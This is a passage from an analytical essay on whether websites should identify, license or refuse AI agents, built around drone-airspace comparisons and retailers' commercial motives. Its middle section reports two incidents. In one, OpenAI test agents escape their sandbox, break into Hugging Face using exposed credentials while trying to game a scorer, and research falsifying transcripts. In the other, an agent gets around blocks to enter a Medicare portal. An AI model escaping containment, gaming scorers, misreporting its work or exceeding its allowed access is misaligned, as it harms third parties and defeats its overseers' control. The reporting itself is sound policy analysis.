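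The file works more like the FAA's map of height limits around an airport than like approval for a flight. It lists general rules for all agents, but the site receives no information about what a particular agent intends to do. Marro and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of the standard so that small sites could adopt it easily. They want site operators to judge a visitor by whether it follows the published rules rather than by whether it is automated.

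Drone operators can compare plans because they all describe airspace with the same coordinates, but websites have no shared way to describe actions. "Change a booking" might include a refund at one airline and only a new seat at another. A2A standardises how agents prove who they are and leaves each deployment to define what they may do. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), which deals with nuclear licensing, defines three permissions for its own field: reading a case file, adding to an existing task and starting a new one. Agreement was possible there because everyone involved handles the same kind of case, whereas shops, banks and airlines have less in common.

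On the web, Cloudflare's Precursor monitors a visitor's behaviour, including cursor movement, throughout a visit. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (Lee and Elmore) reports 206 million Precursor evaluations in one day across 73,438 zones, which are roughly website domains. It found that suspicious behaviour often begins in the middle of a visit, after a single check at the entrance would have let the visitor in, and that control often passes from a person to an agent and back during one visit.

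Precursor checks for signs of automation and abuse, not for departures from an approved plan. It could therefore miss an agent that spends twice what its user allowed, if that agent moves the cursor like a person. It could also flag an agent for machine-like movement when the agent is doing exactly what its user asked.

A website can enforce the withdrawal of permission more directly than a U-space provider can. The provider can cancel a drone's authorisation, but the drone stays in the air until its operator acts. An agent needs the site's server to respond to every request, so once the server stops responding, the agent can do nothing more there, whether or not its operator cooperates.

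The operator may not learn why an agent was blocked, however. Lee and Elmore describe a planned Cloudflare feature that would randomly block suspected bots, test them or let them through, so that attackers can't work out the rules. An honest agent caught by mistake couldn't work them out either, whereas a rejected drone operator at least knows that the plan needs to change.

### One authority and millions of owners

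A drone operator in the US deals with one aviation authority, but an agent comparing fares may visit 30 airline sites, each with its own terms. If 200 agent operators each had to make a separate arrangement with each of 10,000 sites, they would need 2 million arrangements. With one shared register and one format for rules, each operator and site would register once, for a total of 10,200 registrations, and each site could still set its own rules.

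In Australia, a haulier makes one application for a heavy truck, even though every council on the route must consent. An agent operator could similarly submit one application and let each site accept or reject it. Divided ownership therefore affects how a permit system is designed, but need not make it technically unworkable.

The case for giving private owners the same discretion as a public authority is weaker. People accept the power of councils and aviation authorities partly because it comes with duties to the public, and an airline that refuses an agent has no comparable duty to the agent's user. The success of airspace management is therefore evidence that permission systems can work, but not that private owners should decide which agents to admit.

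### Scarce airspace and capacity for sale

Two drones can't safely share a small block of airspace, and the amount of airspace above a city is fixed. But a website that receives too many requests can usually rent more servers, so its problem is who pays for them.

Many sites have started asking agents' operators to pay. Cloudflare's customers send AI crawlers more than a billion "payment required" responses a day, webhosting.today reports, though such a response doesn't mean anyone paid. On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets and an optional identity for agents. Manic (2026) writes in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that this extends paid access from crawlers to any program and any resource.

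This difference weakens the case for refusing agents because of the load they create. If a fare search costs an airline a tenth of a cent, the airline could charge an agent 6 cents for 60 searches and cover its costs. Congestion would still justify a temporary limit, since a small charity's website may not be able to add capacity during a surge in traffic.

Some things websites offer are scarce, such as concert tickets, restaurant tables and the last seat on a flight. For these, the comparison with airspace holds quite well, because one agent's reservation excludes everyone else. A site can settle such conflicts in its own database, without help from other sites.

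### Collisions and harm to the site

Drone operators share flight plans because a pilot can't prevent a collision without knowing where the other drone is going. Most of the trouble an agent causes on a website involves only the site, the agent and its user. For example, a shop can reject an order that exceeds a customer's limit without knowing anything about other agents. Websites therefore don't need an equivalent of the index that drone services use to find each other's plans.

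Marro and colleagues observe that harm often comes from scale rather than intent. One automated form submission may be fine, but hundreds a second could overwhelm a server.

A site can also reverse some mistakes, which weakens the case for strict approval in advance. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", ways to undo an agent's actions, and note that banks already void fraudulent transactions. An airline that can cancel a mistaken booking and resell the seat the same day may not need to examine the agent closely beforehand, though it can't undo the leak of a passport number.

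Rollbacks also have drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that merchants may struggle to predict demand if agents' orders are often reversed, and that users may supervise their agents less if somebody else pays for the errors. One remedy they suggest is to offer rollbacks as a kind of insurance, with a premium or a deductible. For example, an airline could charge $15 to cancel an agent's mistaken booking.

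### Vehicles that police can seize and software that anyone can copy

When police seize a drone, its pilot loses it, but blocking an agent takes nothing away from its operator. Tech Policy Press describes scrapers changing their names when platforms update their blocklists, and bots spreading their requests over many addresses when platforms limit requests. An operator can also start a hundred new copies of an agent for little more than the cost of running them.

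Sites also have trouble detecting agents. Bot-detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026), so counts of agent traffic leave out the agents that hide best. The systems also wrongly flagged 7 to 15% of legitimate traffic in a University of Bamberg study cited in The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*. At those rates, a shop with 950,000 human visits would wrongly block 66,500 to 142,500 of them.

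This difference weakens the analogy most, but mainly for agents whose operators want to hide. A site can still hold a company like Meta to account, but when the operator is anonymous, the site has no equivalent of the police officer who can walk up to a pilot.

### Flight paths and plans an agent makes as it goes

A drone operator can usually describe a flight before take-off, but an agent asked to find a cheap ticket to Denver can't predict which pages it will open, because each choice depends on the previous page. An airline that required a list of pages in advance would get either a useless guess or a request for access to the whole site.

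The airline could instead approve limits on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and how long it has. The proposed Part 108 rules treat drone flights similarly. The difference therefore changes the design but doesn't weaken the case much.

A wide boundary allows poor choices. If Maria's payment mandate sets only a maximum price of $600 for a flight to Denver, her assistant can buy a $590 ticket with two connections when a direct flight costs $450.

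### An illustration with four levels

The scheme below applies these points to an airline's website. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of an existing system.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the airline requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reading | Read public fares and timetables | Nothing | 60 pages an hour for each network address |
| Identified access | Do the same, with an allowance of its own | A valid signature and a session number | 60 pages an hour for each session |
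| Authorised action | Buy a ticket for a named passenger | The user's approval on the airline's own sign-in page | One purchase of up to $600, within 30 minutes |
| Human required | Change a password or passenger name, or spend more than $600 | The user's confirmation of that exact action | One action for each confirmation |

At the open level, a visitor that exceeds the limit gets a puzzle to solve, so that people who share an office connection can continue. Other sites might set different rules. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can choose to block some agents only on pages that carry advertisements, which would suit a newspaper better than an airline.

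Suppose Maria asks her assistant at 10:00 for a ticket to Denver costing no more than $600. The assistant runs in the cloud and shares a network address with other users, who have already opened 58 pages in the past hour. The assistant reads two pages and reaches the limit. It then signs its requests and gets its own allowance. By 10:10 it has read 34 more pages and found a $540 fare.

The assistant now sends Maria to the airline's sign-in page, where she approves one purchase of up to $600 in her own name. Her approval expires at 10:40. At 10:18 the assistant submits an order for the ticket, a $35 seat choice and a $40 bag. The total is $615, so the airline's server refuses the order. The assistant drops the seat choice and submits a new order for $580, which goes through at 10:21.

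The permission is used up, so the server would refuse a second order at 10:25, even for $20. The server has to mark the permission as used before it charges the card. Otherwise, two copies of the assistant could submit $580 orders at the same moment, both orders could succeed, and Maria would pay $1,160.

Most errors in this scheme should lead to a refusal, not withdrawal of the whole permission. The $615 order was an honest mistake, and the server prevented any harm by rejecting it.

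| Event | The airline's response |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a 61st page within an hour | Makes it wait, and keeps the permission in force |
| An order exceeds $600 | Refuses the order, and keeps the permission in force |
| The agent submits three orders over the limit | Withdraws permission to buy and tells Maria |
| A different program presents Maria's token | Withdraws the permission and ends the session |
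| Maria cancels her approval | Withdraws permission to buy |
| The airline withdraws permission from 50 of one operator's sessions in a day | Moves all of that operator's agents to open reading until it has investigated |

The last rule would affect users who had done nothing wrong, so a threshold of 50 is too low for a service with a million users. It may be too high for one with 200. A percentage would be better for large services. Withdrawing approval also doesn't undo a completed purchase. If Maria cancels at 10:30, she still owns the ticket and needs a refund.

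At the highest level, the airline must be sure that a person confirmed the action. Marro and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that may check seats but must get human approval before it books or pays. In their system, the agent's own software asks the user, so the airline has to trust that it did. In the scheme described here, the airline sends the question to Maria's phone itself, which works as long as the agent can't also control the phone. The airline should ask rarely, because people who get too many requests stop reading them.

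Maria could also set a limit on the agent's side. Gupta (2026), in *Cloudflare's new plan for AI agents*, reports that Cloudflare's August tools would give agents spending limits as well as identities. A $600 limit on the assistant's wallet would stop it from buying a $580 ticket from each of two airlines, a duplicate purchase that neither airline could detect alone. But the limit wouldn't ensure that the ticket was in the right name.

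### Judging the scheme by five criteria

For *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021), Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies about how to share out airspace. They derived five criteria from the interviews, which are that a system should be efficient, fair, simple, non-manipulable and scalable. No design can maximise all five at once.

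An efficient system gives resources to those who value them most. Seuken and colleagues criticise the EU's first-come, first-served rule because a surveyor who could fly at any time of day might book early and block an urgent delivery. The airline's page limit is similarly flawed because it treats a stranded traveller's agent the same as one that checks a fare every minute for a curious user. It also blocks agents at 3 a.m., when the servers are idle. The airline could relax the limit at quiet times and charge for extra pages at busy ones, much as Seuken and colleagues would let airspace charges fall to zero when there is no congestion.

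The people Seuken and colleagues interviewed all wanted fairness but disagreed about what it meant. Some thought first come, first served was fair because everybody has the same chance to be first, although it disadvantages operators who can't plan ahead. The scheme treats sessions equally by giving each one 60 pages, but an agent booking for a family of six may need more.

Fairness would also depend on whose signatures the airline accepts. Cloudflare's lists admit only operators with enough traffic, and an operator can lose its place if its traffic stops, according to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*. A new agent could hardly build up traffic if sites admitted only listed agents. The airline could instead accept every valid signature, but then a banned operator could return under a new address.

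The scheme is fairly simple for Maria, who approves one purchase on one page. It is simple for an agent that visits 30 airlines only if the airlines describe their limits in the same way. Small sites would find the upper levels harder. Marro and colleagues built a tool that turns plain-language rules into a permissions file, so almost anyone could post the limits. But enforcing a $600 limit requires a login system that can issue and check detailed permissions, and Marro and colleagues consider such systems too complex for most websites.

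The scheme would scale well because each decision compares a few numbers. Finding the best way to divide airspace among many drones is usually NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. The airline avoids that problem because it doesn't look for the best allocation. Confirmations are harder to scale, since someone with 20 agents that each ask five questions a day would have to answer 100 a day.

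Manipulation is the scheme's main weakness. Seuken and colleagues want systems to be "false-name proof", meaning that nobody gains by pretending to be several participants. Here, an operator that invents 50 sessions can read 3,000 pages an hour instead of 60. The airline wouldn't see this in its records, because every session would appear to obey the limit. Seuken and colleagues describe a similar illusion in school admissions, where parents learn to give first place to a school that is likely to accept their child, so nearly everyone appears to get their first choice.

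A free reservation would invite another kind of abuse. Once the sky becomes crowded, the EU rule encourages drone operators to reserve as much airspace as possible, as early as possible. Maria's 30-minute permission deliberately doesn't hold a seat for her. If it did, a competitor could open 180 sessions, renew them every half hour and keep a 180-seat plane empty.

The airline could set each operator's allowance by its number of users, but operators would have a reason to invent users. Seuken and colleagues raise the same objection to giving drone operators tokens according to how often they fly, since some would make pointless flights to get more. A charge for each page would be harder to cheat, because at one cent a page, 3,000 pages cost $30 whether they go to one session or 50. But an agent could avoid the charge by posing as a person, unless the airline charged people to look up fares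 too.

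## Whether checks at the point of entry would prevent harm

A $600 spending limit works on an agent that submits its order to the airline and accepts the answer. Premise 1 is the broader claim that site operators bear harm from agents and can stop it at the point of entry. How often they can stop it depends mainly on where the harm comes from.

### Three sources of harm

Some harm comes from honest agents doing what their users asked. Suppose concert tickets go on sale at 10:00 and 5,000 people have told the same assistant to buy some. If each agent opens 12 pages in the first minute, the ticket site receives 60,000 requests, or 1,000 a second, though each agent has acted reasonably. If the agents sign their requests, the site can limit that assistant to 100 requests a second. The agents' last pages then arrive after ten minutes, and people using ordinary browsers don't have to wait. Without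 signatures, the site might have to slow everyone down.

Honest agents can also buy the wrong thing. An agent that orders the wrong $30 printer cartridge under a $50 limit passes every check. The remedy is a refund, which works just as well if the shop never identified the agent.

Other agents exceed their instructions to finish a task, by going outside its scope or around an obstacle, although nobody directs them to do harm. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

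The third source is attackers, who can run their own agents or take over someone else's. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, warns that attackers may subtly manipulate an agent to exploit its broad, legitimate permissions. Identification does not stop a hijacked agent, but narrow permission limits the damage. If Maria's assistant may buy only one ticket in her name, a hijacker can do no more than that. An attacker's own agent is harder to deal with, because its operator won't ask for permission.

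### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them as agents in a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents began getting out of that environment on 8 July. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and some flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into part of the company's production infrastructure and download four private code repositories.

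Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway.

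These findings are based on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, but still did not know which model the attacker had used when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its internal systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

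A rule that agents must identify themselves would probably have changed little. OpenAI had not intended these agents to reach Hugging Face, so it had no reason to give them identifiers to use there. The agents also sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, where a signature could have been lost. And Hugging Face could not have refused every unsigned request without shutting out human users.

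Stricter authorisation might have helped more. One agent found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and confirmed that the accounts could add material to the platform. Hugging Face's systems treated whoever held these credentials as a customer. If each credential had expired after a week or covered a single project, fewer would have been useful. But one weakness was in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, so an agent might have got in with a new account.

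Ordinary security would have made the most difference on Hugging Face's side. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. These measures work against both human intruders and programs.

OpenAI could have acted before the attack began. It missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment used six exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around the same time, an internal team noticed that an agent had gained unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in, but a prompt warning would have given Hugging Face about six weeks to look for exposed credentials.

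On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier run of the same evaluation, but the on-call team advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after agents caused an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline. It resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI would have prevented the break-in if it had kept the tests suspended until it understood what the agents were doing, and only OpenAI could have kept them suspended.

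### The breach of the Medicare data portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent entered a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's research team had been using an internal model to research public spending on medicine, and that the agent was repeatedly blocked but "found a way around those blocks". It read public and non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics and wrote files to the server. The portal held spending data, and the government had no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that investigators were also checking whether the incident had compromised three other government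 systems.

Documents later released in parliament show that the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal when that failed (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent needed no account or password because a flaw let visitors give instructions to the server through the public page.

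A signature on the agent's requests would not have fixed that flaw. It would have put OpenAI's name in the server's logs, but Services Australia seems to have learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI, so nobody was searching the logs for it. Requiring a login might have kept the agent out, but it would also have made every researcher and journalist register to read public statistics.

A more selective gate could have used the earlier refusals. If the institute had warned other government sites that a particular agent kept trying to reach closed data, Services Australia could have watched that agent or turned it away. This would have required a shared warning system and an identifier that stayed the same across sites. Sites would also have had to tolerate some failed attempts, since harmless agents run into closed pages too. Finding and fixing the flaw would have been simpler, and would also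 have stopped human intruders.

Faster notification would have shortened the time during which others could have exploited the same flaw, though it could not have prevented the breach.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
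| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 88 days before Services Australia confirmed the flaw. It took up to 54 days to find the incident, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The remaining 29 days or more are harder to excuse, because the company already knew about the incident. Albanese also objected that OpenAI had written to a mailbox meant for public tips.

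The registries proposed for Web Bot Auth would give sites a contact address for each agent's operator, but in this case the operator needed a contact at the site. A better address might have saved a day or two, while a duty to report a known breach within 72 hours could have saved nearly four weeks.

### Agents that will never register

Attackers who run their own agents have no reason to identify them. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

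Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, so no AI company can monitor its use or shut it down. When a reseller passes on access to a commercial model, the developer may see only the reseller's account. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that also sell "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards have been bypassed.

Attackers who use AI agents already commit other offences, and a law against unregistered agents would only add one more. The same problem arises with drone pilots who deliberately ignore flight limits. The NCSC also found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. A site that repairs known flaws and protects its passwords can therefore keep out many of these agents without identifying them as agents.

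The main objection to gatekeeping as a way to prevent harm is that gates stop only cooperative agents, which are the least dangerous. The two OpenAI incidents also show that a cooperative operator's agents can break a site's rules. OpenAI counts as cooperative by the usual test because it signs requests from some of its products, but the agents in these incidents still did not follow the rules. A site that trusts a signature is also trusting the operator's control over its agents, and OpenAI's control was poor in June and July.

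### What gates could still do

Supporters of gatekeeping can reply that registration would leave fewer unidentified agents to examine. In the example of the shop with 1,000,000 visits, the filter stopped 53,600 harmless visitors and 900 malicious agents. If 90% of the harmless agents signed their requests and the shop let them through, the filter would stop the same 900 malicious agents but only 13,910 harmless visitors (9,500 people and 4,410 agents). At $5 for each mistaken refusal, the filter would break even if a malicious visit cost about $77 on average, instead of $298.

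The shop would catch more attackers only if it used the savings to make its filter stricter. It would also have to limit the exemption to requests with signatures it had reason to trust, since attackers can sign requests too. This benefit is still conjecture, because few agents sign consistently and no measurement from a real site shows that signing has made the rest of its traffic easier to police.

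There is better evidence that attribution is too slow. OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents until a week after the break-in ended. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so some of the information needed to trace the agents was in Hugging Face's records. If the agents had carried an identifier with a contact address, Hugging Face might have called OpenAI on the first day.

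That remedy is untested, and the agents' behaviour gives some reason to doubt it would work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts examined contained some false output, all of it small in scale. An agent willing to do this might also remove or replace its identifier. The operator could instead attach the identifier at its own network boundary to keep it out of the agent's reach, but these agents had also found a way around OpenAI's network controls.

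Sites could also use gates to withdraw access from an agent that misbehaves. This works when access depends on a credential, and Hugging Face revoked the credentials the agents had used. But the effect can be brief. On 5 July OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials for the internal service they had broken into, and over the next day it blocked the routes they had used. By 8 July agents had found a new way to leave each other messages there. The Medicare agent never had an account, so Services Australia had no credentials to revoke.

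The last reply is that a site needs its own protection in case a developer's safeguards fail. Both incidents support this. OpenAI did not stop its agents in time, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion at least four days before OpenAI linked it to its agents. But Hugging Face detected it with software that looks for signs of intrusion, not by checking which agents had permission to enter. The Hugging Face incident is therefore good evidence that sites should not rely on developers, but only weak evidence that they should license agents.

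### Information, incentive and means

Whether a site or an agent's operator is better placed to prevent harm depends on what each can see, what it stands to lose and what it can do.

| | Agent operator | Site operator |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The agent's instructions, its reasoning and its activity on every site | The requests of every visitor to one site, whichever model they use |
| Incentive | Damage to its reputation and possible legal penalties | Direct losses from an attack or an overload |
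| Means | Can stop the agent everywhere | Can protect its own systems |

The operator usually has much better information about an agent's purpose than the service the agent enters. Investigators could read, in OpenAI's transcripts, agents' reasons for joining an attack that the agents recognised as out of scope. Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder was doing from a log of more than 17,000 events. But the operator's information can prevent harm only if the operator looks at it in time, and OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach in its records.

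OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. That is plausible, since the company had turned them off for the tests, but Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in its report. If OpenAI is right, agents in testing can be more dangerous to other people's websites than public products are.

A developer also can't see what people do with its competitors' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's reports on misuse, and adds that capable attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. A site receives requests from agents built on any of these models, though it may not be able to tell the agents from people.

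The site has a stronger incentive than the company running the agent to prevent damage to the site. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, hire forensic specialists and replace credentials because of an experiment it had no part in. OpenAI had a reason to continue that experiment, and pausing it would have delayed the company while mainly protecting others. Penalties for harm to third parties could narrow this gap. After the Medicare breach, Albanese said that a government taskforce would consider possible law enforcement and legislation, and that the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

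OpenAI could do far more to stop its agents than Hugging Face could. By 25 July it had halted all use of the research model that carried out most of the attack, which protected every website from it. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, and they could have gone elsewhere, as the Medicare agent did after its first target refused it. The operator should therefore be the first line of defence against agents that exceed their instructions. When the operator is itself an attacker running an open model, the site has to depend on its own security.

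Agent-side safeguards can even hinder that security. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

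## Whether site operators would misuse the power to refuse

Under Premise 4, site operators would use the power to refuse mainly to prevent harm. They have a strong incentive to prevent damage to their sites, but they also have an incentive to protect their revenue, and one block can do both. Refusing an agent for commercial reasons isn't necessarily wrong, since businesses may generally choose whom they deal with. It is harder to defend if the operator presents the refusal as a safety measure, or blocks other companies' agents while its own agent does the same things.

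### What a site can lose when agents do the shopping

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Most of that money comes from sponsored listings in search results, according to Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent*. A person looking for the cheapest kettle sees several of these listings before finding it, but an agent given the same task can ignore them, so sellers would probably pay less for the space if agents did most of the searching. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers like Amazon to resist agents because these companies want to sell human attention to advertisers and suggest extra purchases.

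Shops also want information about their customers. TechRepublic's *AI Shopping Traffic Raises Retail Customer Data Concerns* (2026) reports that brands want purchases completed on their own sites so that they keep the resulting data. If an agent compares six kettles and buys one, the shop still learns the delivery address, but the agent's operator knows more about why the customer chose that kettle.

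Banks could lose cheap deposits. A customer with $10,000 in an account paying 0.5% might never get round to moving it, but an agent could find a bank paying 4% and earn the customer another $350 a year.

These losses can determine whether a shop refuses agents. Suppose 1,000 of a shop's customers start ordering through an agent. The shop makes $4 on the goods in each order, plus $3 from advertising and add-ons when a person visits the site. Orders from agents bring in none of that $3 and cost an extra $1 each in fraud and refunds.

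| | Admits the agent | Blocks it, and 60% of customers order by hand | Blocks it, and 30% order by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Profit on goods | $4,000 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| Advertising and add-ons | $0 | $1,800 | $900 |
| Extra fraud and refunds | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $3,000 | $4,200 | $2,100 |

If 60% of the customers come back, blocking the agent brings the shop $4,200, which is $1,200 more than admitting it. Blocking would be more profitable even if the agent caused no fraud, because admitting it would then bring in $4,000. Without the advertising and add-ons, blocking would bring in only $2,400, and the shop would do better to admit the agent. The shop could truthfully announce that agents cause more fraud, even though advertising and add-ons were what made blocking more profitable.

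If only 30% of customers would come back after the shop refused their agent, the shop should admit the agent. A shop that customers feel they can't do without therefore loses less by refusing agents than its competitors do. This fits the fact that Amazon refuses agents while Shopify, whose merchants are mostly much smaller, welcomes them. It doesn't explain why Walmart, which is enormous, lets Muse in.

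### The reasons companies gave in 2026

In October, Williams-Sonoma barred customers' agents from shopping on its sites without its written permission. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that the new terms also require automated tools to identify themselves and make customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, "whether or not you authorized that activity." The company, which has its own AI assistant, Olive, did not respond to KQED's request for comment before publication.

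Other companies did explain themselves, but most of their refusals also served a commercial interest.

| Company | What it said | What the refusal also protects |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Muse is a security and privacy risk and does not identify itself | Advertising and Amazon's own assistant |
| United | Agents could expose customer data and break federal rules | Direct contact with passengers |
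| JPMorgan Chase | Sharing passwords with agents is unsafe | Direct contact with account holders |
| Charles Schwab | Few clients want to hand over their credentials | Money that clients keep at Schwab |
| Yelp | Agents must pay for its data licence | Licence revenue |

The two kinds of reason can overlap closely. Schwab's trial interface leaves out transfers, which protects clients from a hijacked agent but also makes it harder for a well-behaved agent to move their savings to a competitor. JPMorgan's conduct supports its stated reason somewhat better, because the bank accepts outside software that connects through open banking providers. A bank that mainly wanted to keep other companies away from its customers would have resisted those connections too.

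An August audit by the agent security company Billions Network found that retailers such as Target sometimes "block shopping agents by accident", according to CNBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Counting blocked agents therefore can't establish how many companies are acting in bad faith.

A better test is what a company does after the agent's operator fixes the stated problem. Amazon was still keeping agents out in late November, according to CNBC, although Meta had begun to sign some of Muse's requests. But Meta had signed so few that Amazon's complaint may still have been accurate.

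Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has given more direct evidence. CNBC reports that he expects Amazon to work with outside agents "over time", provided the partnerships offer the right "value exchange". Meeting a security standard would not satisfy that condition, which suggests that security is not Amazon's only concern.

### Amazon's own shopping assistants

In May 2026 Amazon replaced its shopping chatbot, Rufus, with an assistant called Alexa for Shopping. More than 300 million customers had used Rufus in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). A shopper can have Alexa watch a laptop's price and then ask it to buy the laptop once the price drops. People use outside agents such as Muse for similar tasks.

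Amazon earns more when customers use its own assistant. Modern Retail reports that Amazon credited Rufus with nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales and said Rufus users were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, though some of them were probably closer to buying anyway. Jassy told investors that some of the products an AI interface recommends will be sponsored, so Amazon may be able to keep its advertising income if shoppers move from the search page to Alexa, but it would have no such assurance if they moved to Muse.

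Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, compared this to a store that lets customers bring a personal shopper only if the shopper works for the store. "That’s not a personal shopper — that’s a sales associate," he said in a statement to The Verge, quoted in Techyes' *Amazon perplexity ai shopping agent block*. Perplexity has its own interest in the argument, but the difference matters to a customer who wants to know whether the same kettle is cheaper elsewhere.

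Amazon does have a security reason to treat Alexa differently. Alexa runs on Amazon's own systems, so no other company needs to store the customer's Amazon password. TechSpot reports that Amazon said Muse captures users' credentials, while Meta said Muse's AI never sees them. Both can be true, since Meta's cloud stores the credentials even if the model can't read them. Amazon could remove the need for a shared password by offering agents a separate sign-in, as Poppy's partners do.

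Amazon also sends an agent to other companies' websites. When Amazon doesn't stock a product, its Buy for Me feature can buy it from the brand's own site. Amazon says the selection has grown from 65,000 products to more than half a million. Some retailers complained that they had never opted in. The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead* reports that they also objected that customers could order products that didn't exist.

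Yet in its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon argued that agents should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate." Amazon can claim to follow this principle better than Meta does, because it lets brands opt out of Buy for Me by email, whereas Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from Muse. But Amazon expects agents to stay out of its own store until it agrees, while it has assumed that other stores consent unless they opt out. If Amazon believed agents were dangerous without the site's agreement, it would presumably have asked those stores first.

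### What site operators can fairly say

Agents still make expensive mistakes. In a Visa study that CNBC describes, 22 AI models attempted shopping tasks such as buying a television or a laptop, and they failed about 43% of the test runs. In more than half of the failed runs, or more than 21% of all runs, the agent bought a product that didn't meet the customer's requirements. If a fifth of real orders from agents came back and each return cost the shop $15 in postage and handling, returns would cost the shop an average of $3 per agent order. Visa sells payment services for agents, so the result doesn't favor its own business.

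Serving a page also costs a site money, whether or not anybody sees the advertisement beside it, and Cloudflare points out that a site has no incentive to cover the cost of visitors who bring it no value. A newspaper that blocks agents for this reason is protecting the income that pays for its articles. If such a refusal counted as misuse, every publisher would have to subsidise the companies that run agents.

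Businesses also have an interest in choosing their partners. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which are supposed to get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. California has required this since 2021, after restaurants complained that apps were listing them without permission. The comparison works less well for an agent that acts for a single customer and doesn't advertise any shop, which is more like a friend collecting a takeaway.

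Agents made only 0.4% of e-commerce purchases worldwide, and 0.2% by value, according to research by the consultancy Bain that CNBC cites. Amazon can't have lost much advertising revenue at that level, so its commercial motive, if it has one, must be the losses it expects later. The figures are low partly because some sites block agents from buying.

### When one company filters traffic for many sites

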